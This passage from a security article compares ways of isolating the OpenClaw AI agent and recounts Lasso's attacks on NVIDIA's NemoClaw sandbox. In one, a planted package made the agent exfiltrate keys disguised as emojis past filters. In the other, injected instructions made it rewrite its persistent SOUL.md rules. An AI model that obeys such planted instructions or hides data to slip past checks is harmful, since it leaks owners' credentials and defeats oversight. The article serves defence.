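A separate computer gives less protection if the owner sets it up like the old one. Signing in to a personal Apple account can bring over documents, messages and saved passwords. Logging in to the usual mailbox gives the agent the same mail as before. OpenClaw's developers tell companies that share an agent to use a dedicated machine and not to sign it in to personal Apple or Google accounts or to a personal password manager. The same reasoning applies to a Mac mini at home.

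The spare computer is also on the home network, where it may be able to reach the router, a backup drive and any folders the laptop shares. Since it runs day and night, usually with nobody looking at its screen, an attacker may keep control of it longer than they would a laptop that its owner closes every evening.

### NVIDIA's NemoClaw

NemoClaw, NVIDIA's sandboxed environment for OpenClaw, runs the agent in a container, separate from the host's files and network. TechTalks' *Why sandboxing OpenClaw doesn’t stop data exfiltration* describes two attacks on it by the security firm Lasso, neither of which involved escaping the container.

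In the first, the agent was working on a program to track cryptocurrency prices and installed a package that Lasso had prepared. Package managers can run a script as soon as they download a package, and this package's script had the agent read a configuration file containing access keys. It disguised the keys as a string of emojis, which got them past OpenClaw's filters and GitHub's scan for leaked secrets. NemoClaw recognised the script as malicious only after the keys had left.

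In Lasso's second attack, instructions planted in a text file made the agent rewrite SOUL.md, where OpenClaw keeps the agent's character and standing rules. OpenClaw loads this file at the start of every session, so the attacker's instructions remained in force after the original task ended.

NVIDIA replied that the attacks were outside its bug bounty programme because the sandbox had behaved as configured. The reply is accurate, and AWS and Anthropic gave other researchers similar answers. Noy Pearl of Lasso objects that this answer suits a program that always behaves the same way, whereas an agent's behaviour can change with the text it reads.

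Pearl also argues that no fixed rule can fully protect an agent connected to the outside world. This is slightly overstated, because a credential broker would have kept the real keys out of the configuration file, and the script would have found only placeholders. But Pearl is right about data the agent must read to do its job, which no broker can hide. For such data, Pearl proposes that the sandbox record which sensitive files the agent has opened and block it from sending anything derived from them to an unfamiliar server. In doubtful cases, a second model would compare the outgoing data with the user's original request. This would probably catch some leaks, but attackers could try to deceive the second model too.

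Making SOUL.md read-only would stop the agent from rewriting it, but owners could no longer change the agent's habits by telling it to in a chat, an ability Pearl describes as a core feature. It might be sensible to let the agent propose changes for the owner to approve outside the sandbox, because such changes are rare enough for a person to read.

NemoClaw was still much better than no sandbox. Pearl points out that the same attack on a developer's unprotected computer would have reached SSH keys, cloud credentials, browser cookies and other services on the machine.

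### One hijacking on three machines

Suppose an owner asks OpenClaw to compare washing machine prices, and an instruction planted on one of the sites makes the agent run an attacker's program. The agent could be running on a laptop, a spare computer or a virtual machine (VM). The laptop has OpenClaw's default settings and the owner's usual accounts. The spare computer is a Mac mini signed in to the same accounts. The VM is newly installed, shares no folders or clipboard with its host, and has only accounts that the owner created for the agent. All three can contact any address on the internet.

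| | Daily laptop | Spare computer | Clean VM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files within reach | Everything the owner can open | Files on the Mac mini, including any that sync from the owner's accounts | Whatever the owner copied in |
| Logins and keys | Browser sessions, SSH keys and cloud keys | Those used on the Mac mini, perhaps with synced passwords | The agent's own accounts |
| Owner's mailbox | The attacker can read it and send mail | The same | Only messages forwarded to the agent |
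| Home network | Reachable | Reachable | Often reachable unless the VM's settings block it |
| Attacks on other people | Possible while the laptop is on | Possible day and night | Possible while the VM runs |
| Recovery | Reinstall the laptop and replace every login on it | Erase the Mac mini and replace every login on it | Delete the VM and replace the agent's few logins |

The Mac mini protects files that exist only on the laptop, and the owner can keep working on the laptop during the clean-up. It doesn't make the mailbox any safer. If the Mac mini had its own accounts and a separate guest network, it would protect the owner about as well as the VM does.

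The clean VM is also the least useful of the three as a personal assistant. An owner can make it somewhat more useful by forwarding particular emails to the agent's address and giving it read-only access to a calendar. The agent could then suggest a time for a dentist's appointment, but the owner would have to book it.
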